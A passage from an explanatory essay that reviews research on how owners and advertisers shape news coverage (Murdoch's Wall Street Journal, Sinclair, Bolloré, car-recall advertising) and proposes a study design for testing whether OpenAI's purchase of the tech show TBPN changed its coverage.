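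Snider and Page, in *Does Media Ownership Affect Media Stands?*, studied another part of the same law, which let existing broadcasters use new airwaves for free. Estimates of the airwaves' value ranged from $11 billion to $70 billion, and broadcasters lobbied hard to keep them. Snider and Page concluded that the owners' economic interests had affected the news, but they warned against generalizing from a case with such unusually high stakes.

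Both studies cover a single law, and neither type of owner was a random sample of the industry. Companies that own television stations might differ in other ways that affect their newspapers, such as being larger. Still, the contrast with the film reviews is striking, especially as News Corp's critics were also writing about their owner's products.

OpenAI can have as much at stake as the broadcasters did, since 1% of the company is worth more than $12 billion. But OpenAI owns one small show, while the broadcasters could hope to influence Congress because together they owned much of the country's television news.

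### Advertisers and car recalls

TBPN also has to consider its sponsors, about ten of which had returned by July. In *Advertising Spending and Media Bias*, Beattie, Durante and colleagues (2021) studied how American newspapers covered car safety recalls. Carmakers would like newspapers to ignore recalls, but readers want to know if their cars are unsafe.

Using data from 2000 to 2014, Beattie and colleagues found that newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by car manufacturers that had advertised with them more regularly over the previous two years. The gap was wider for more severe recalls. They also found suggestive evidence that less coverage led to more road deaths.

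Newspapers that competed with other newspapers for readers were less biased, presumably because readers could find a missing story in another paper. But competition from online platforms for advertising made the bias worse, probably because it left newspapers less able to afford losing a carmaker's money.

Carmakers choose where to advertise, so some of the gap could reflect a preference for newspapers that already covered them leniently. The finding about severe recalls matters most for TBPN because it supports the suspicion that jokes about OpenAI's small failures are weak evidence of how the hosts would treat a big one.

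### The Wall Street Journal's front page

A change of owner allows a cleaner test, because researchers can compare an outlet's coverage before and after the sale. The news changes too, so in a good study they also measure the change in coverage at a control, an outlet that did not change hands, and subtract it from the change at the outlet that was sold. Statisticians call this "difference-in-differences".

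*Changing Owners, Changing Content* (Archer and Clinton, 2017) compares political coverage in the Wall Street Journal before and after Rupert Murdoch bought it, with the New York Times as the main control. Six coders read every weekday front-page story and unsigned editorial in the two papers from 2007, 2008 and three months of 2004, and marked those about politics. The table shows the share of front-page stories that were political. "Before" covers January to July 2007.

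| Newspaper | Before the sale | After the sale | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal | 29.9% | 47.1% | +17.3 points |
| New York Times | 59.8% | 66.6% | +6.8 points |
| Difference between them | 30.0 points | 19.5 points | 10.5 points narrower |

Political coverage rose 17 points under Murdoch, but about 7 of those points probably came from the news, since the Times also ran more politics in 2008, an election year. That leaves about 10 points as the estimated effect of Murdoch's ownership. When Archer and Clinton compared the same calendar weeks in the two years, their estimate rose to 15.

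Because an election could still affect one paper more than another, Archer and Clinton removed every story about candidates and campaigns. The difference between the Journal and the Times still narrowed by about 11 points after the sale. They also compared the Journal with two more papers, using the first full week of each month. In that sample, the Journal's political share rose by 21 points, USA Today's by about 3 and the Washington Post's by about 2. The share of editorials about politics, already around 80% at both the Journal and the Times, rose by about 8 points at the Journal and 6 at the Times. The difference between those two increases could be due to chance.

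The study measures how much political coverage the Journal printed, not how fairly it treated anyone, and Murdoch may just have thought that politics would sell newspapers. The study also shows a limit of the Journal's special committee, because an owner can change what a paper covers without giving an order that an editor would report. The committee had received no complaints about interference by April 2008, although the front page was already becoming more political.

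Pew Research Center (2011) found that stories about the media took up 2% of the Journal's front-page space in 2007 and almost none afterwards. The drop could reflect News Corp's self-interest as a media company, but the Journal's own sale was one of the biggest media stories of 2007, and its front page also lost most of its coverage of health and education.

### Sinclair and other television chains

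The Sinclair Broadcast Group, which owns nearly 200 American television stations, is the most studied owner in this research. For *Local News and National Politics* (2019), Martin and McCrain collected transcripts of weekday news from 743 stations for June to December 2017 and split them into 7.4 million segments of two and a half minutes each. On September 1, Sinclair bought a group that included ten stations with their own news programmes. Martin and McCrain compared the acquired stations with others in the same local markets.

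After the purchase, the share of time the stations spent on national politics rose by about three percentage points relative to the other stations. That is just under a minute in a half-hour programme, but a 25% increase over the average. The share spent on local politics fell by about one and a half points.

Martin and McCrain measured political slant by how often each station used phrases typical of Republicans or Democrats in Congress. The acquired stations moved to the right by about one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average station and a fairly conservative one. The study's main weaknesses are that it covers few stations and only four months after the sale.

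Some of this may reflect cost-cutting rather than Sinclair's politics, because producing one segment and showing it on every station is cheaper than sending reporters to dozens of town councils. Martin and McCrain found that coverage of Donald Trump's scandals rose about as much as coverage of foreign policy, which fits cost-cutting better than loyalty to a Republican president. Even when a study measures a change in coverage well, it may not show why the owner made it.

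Wanner, Hager and Field (2025), in *Does Local News Stay Local?*, found a similar shift toward national subjects in the YouTube captions of eight stations that Sinclair bought between 2014 and 2017. Words such as "president" and "federal" were more typical of stations Sinclair already owned, while "snow" and "school" were more typical of stations it had not yet bought. Their data were very uneven. They had 16,640 videos from before a purchase and 3,296 from after one for 2014, but only 696 and 1,788 for 2016.

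*Media Consolidation* (Martin, Mastrorocco and Ornaghi, 2026) compared Sinclair with the two other largest chains, Nexstar and Gray, using acquisitions in the 2010s. Mentions of local places fell by around 10% at stations Sinclair bought, rose by a similar amount at Nexstar's and did not clearly change at Gray's. The decline in local coverage at Sinclair's stations therefore can't be generalized to all large chains.

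An older study, Gentzkow and Shapiro's *What Drives Media Slant?*, seems to contradict the Sinclair research. It measured the political language of American daily newspapers and found that readers' preferences accounted for about 20% of the differences between them, and the owner's identity for far less. Most owners probably give readers what they want, while a few have an agenda. An average across hundreds of owners is therefore weak evidence about OpenAI, which bought TBPN to change how people talk about AI.

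### Hosts and guests on French television

Research from France is the most applicable to TBPN's format because it measures whom hosts invite. *Hosting Media Bias* (Cagé, Hengel and colleagues, 2024) covers 2.1 million French television and radio shows from 2002 to 2020, with more than 21,000 hosts. It classifies politicians, activists and think tank commentators by political leaning and measures how much airtime each group received.

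They then followed 4,456 hosts who worked on more than one channel. The more a host's mix of left-wing and right-wing guests changes from one channel to another, the more likely it is that the channel, rather than the host, is responsible. A later version of the study, *Political Bias in the Media* (Cagé, Hengel and colleagues, 2025), estimates that decisions by the outlet explain three quarters of the differences in political coverage, and that hosts' own preferences matter little.

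In 2015 the billionaire Vincent Bolloré took control of the company behind the Canal Plus television channels. The radical right's share of political speaking time on his channels then rose by 5.5 percentage points relative to other channels, where it had been 7.6%. The change was larger on the news channel CNews. *Hosting Media Bias* (Cagé, Hengel and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of this research, put it at nearly 15 points by 2019–20.

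The hosts who stayed under Bolloré changed their guest lists almost as much as the channels did overall. The chance that a host stayed fell by 15 percentage points, from 51%, and most of those who left did not reappear on any channel in the data. Hosts who had already invited more radical-right guests were more likely to stay.

Cagé and colleagues also examined journalists' salaries and found that the new owner had to pay almost nothing extra for this compliance, which they attribute to journalists' weak bargaining position in a struggling industry. Coogan and Hays are in a far stronger position, with money and a following of their own, but their producers are not. One of those producers handles nearly all the guests.

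The French study is about an owner's politics, whereas OpenAI has a commercial interest in a particular company's reputation. TBPN's hosts could protect that reputation without changing their guest list. The study also covers only one takeover. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that keeping the same hosts is enough to keep the show from changing.

### Whether audiences react

Lehane argues that OpenAI would lose by interfering, because TBPN works only if people trust it. But television viewers don't seem to punish owners much for interfering. Martin and colleagues found no drop in news ratings after Sinclair bought a station, and could rule out a fall of more than about 2.7%. They point out that owners have more freedom to interfere when viewers care so little.

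TBPN's viewers may be less forgiving of slant than Sinclair's. People watch local news partly for weather and sports results, which Sinclair has no reason to slant. TBPN offers mostly opinion about technology companies, and many of its viewers know those companies well.

Disclosing a conflict of interest may help people less than one would hope. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked volunteers to guess the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had a better look at it. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high, and they exaggerated more when they had to disclose this. Guessers who heard the disclosure became more sceptical, but not by enough, and ended up worse off than those who heard none.

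The advisers in the experiment were strangers with no reputation to protect, and advising someone about coins in a jar is very different from hosting a talk show. Coogan and Hays also know that regular viewers know who owns the show, so a spoken reminder would probably not change what the hosts say. It would mainly help new viewers, though the experiment suggests they would still discount the hosts' praise too little.

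### Why the results differ

The studies of Murdoch, Sinclair and Bolloré show that a new owner can change an outlet's subjects, slant or guests, but none measures how the outlet covered its owner's business. The four studies in the table examine coverage in which an owner or advertiser had money at stake.

| Study | What the company wanted | Could the audience easily check? | Did coverage favour the company? |
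|---|---|---|---|
| DellaVigna and Hermle | Better reviews for its films | Yes, by seeing the film | No |
| Gilens and Hertzman | Permission to own more stations | No | It differed with owners' interests |
| Snider and Page | Free airwaves worth billions | No | Yes |
| Beattie and colleagues | Little publicity for its recalls | Only if another outlet covered the recall | Yes |

The film critics' employers had the least to gain from bias, which would have been easy to see. Dozens of critics review the same film in the same week, so one who praised a bad film would stand out. Critics also sign their reviews and want to be hired elsewhere. Few readers in 1996 could tell whether an article about station ownership had left out a good objection, and probably even fewer remembered who wrote it.

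DellaVigna and Hermle offer similar explanations for their result: the value of a good reputation, the low returns to bias and the way conglomerates are organized. The last gives less reason to expect independence at TBPN. Many layers of management separated a critic at the Journal from anyone who sold Fox's films, whereas Coogan and Hays report to an executive responsible for OpenAI's public standing and help sell its products.

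Because these differences vary together, four studies can't show which matters most, but they do suggest where to look for an effect of ownership. TBPN's hosts are in roughly the position of the film critics when they discuss a new version of Codex, which viewers can try for themselves, but they are closer to the newspapers of 1996 when they discuss state AI laws or the effect of data centres on electricity bills.

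### How to test TBPN

A researcher could compare TBPN's broadcasts before and after the sale using full transcripts. The 30-minute versions would be unsuitable because a change in what the editors cut could look like a change in what the hosts said. The "before" period could run from March 2025, when the daily show began, to December 2025. It should exclude January to March 2026, when the sale talks may already have been under way. That gives about 200 broadcasts before the sale and, so far, about 160 after it, or around ten million words in total.

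The most useful measure would be how often the show skips bad news. Coogan has said he prepares by reading the Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times, among others. A researcher could list every damaging story those two papers ran about OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, and check whether TBPN discussed it within two days. Using outside newspapers matters because TBPN's transcripts don't show which stories it ignored.

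TBPN's coverage of Google, Anthropic and Meta would serve as one control. Suppose TBPN covered 50% of the damaging stories about OpenAI before the sale and 35% afterwards, while its coverage of such stories about the other three fell from 45% to 40%. A general loss of interest in bad news could explain 5 points of the 15-point drop for OpenAI, and the other 10 would need a different explanation.

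Other technology shows would be a second control and would help show whether OpenAI's bad news had become less interesting, though none is ideal. Bloomberg's daily technology programme has a similar schedule but is backed by a newsroom. The hosts of *All-In* resemble TBPN's, but they invest in technology companies and their show is weekly. *Hard Fork*, a New York Times podcast, covers the same stories, but the Times is suing OpenAI.

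For the stories TBPN did discuss, two people could independently mark whether a host criticized the company in his own words, asked a follow-up question or mentioned who owns the show. They should work from text with the dates removed and the companies' names replaced by letters, though they would often recognize ChatGPT from details such as its billion users. A computer could find the relevant passages, but people would need to check the results. Martin and McCrain had assistants code 10,000 segments by hand for this purpose. The guest lists would allow another comparison like the one in the French study.

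The number of damaging stories limits such a study more than the number of episodes. The table shows roughly how many damaging stories the study would need for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the share TBPN covers, at the usual 5% significance threshold. The last column assumes that coverage of competitors stays at 50%, and gives the number needed for OpenAI and for its competitors in each period.

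| Drop in coverage of damaging OpenAI stories | Stories per period, OpenAI only | Stories per group and period, with competitors as a control |
|---|---|---|
| From 50% to 40% | 385 | 780 |
| From 50% to 33% | 135 | 275 |
| From 50% to 25% | 55 | 120 |

A study done now could detect whether the hosts had halved their coverage of OpenAI's bad news. It would need 120 damaging stories about OpenAI from eight months, or about three for every four broadcasts, which seems feasible. It would probably miss a drop of a fifth, because detecting that would take 780 stories, which seems too many to find in that time.

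Only one show changed hands, which also makes it hard to rule out chance. If a researcher compares TBPN with five other shows, TBPN has a one in six chance of showing the largest drop even if the sale had no effect. Reducing that chance to 5% would take 19 other shows. Archer and Clinton had the same problem, with one newspaper sold and three controls, but the Journal changed so much more than the others that luck is an unlikely explanation.

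The researcher should also check whether TBPN was already changing before the sale. It grew from a small podcast into a daily broadcast within a year, and its hosts may have become more cautious as more executives agreed to come on. One test is to repeat the comparison using September 2025 as a false sale date. If coverage of OpenAI also changed around then, the comparison using the real date would be suspect.

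Even a clear result could not separate the effects of ownership from those of the marketing work, since both began with the sale. Some sponsors had returned by July, which might help a little in judging the effect of advertising. The researcher should publish the rules for choosing and marking stories before reading any transcripts, and keep collecting transcripts until OpenAI sells shares to the public. A study that stopped in December 2026 would miss the months when a damaging story could harm the company most.
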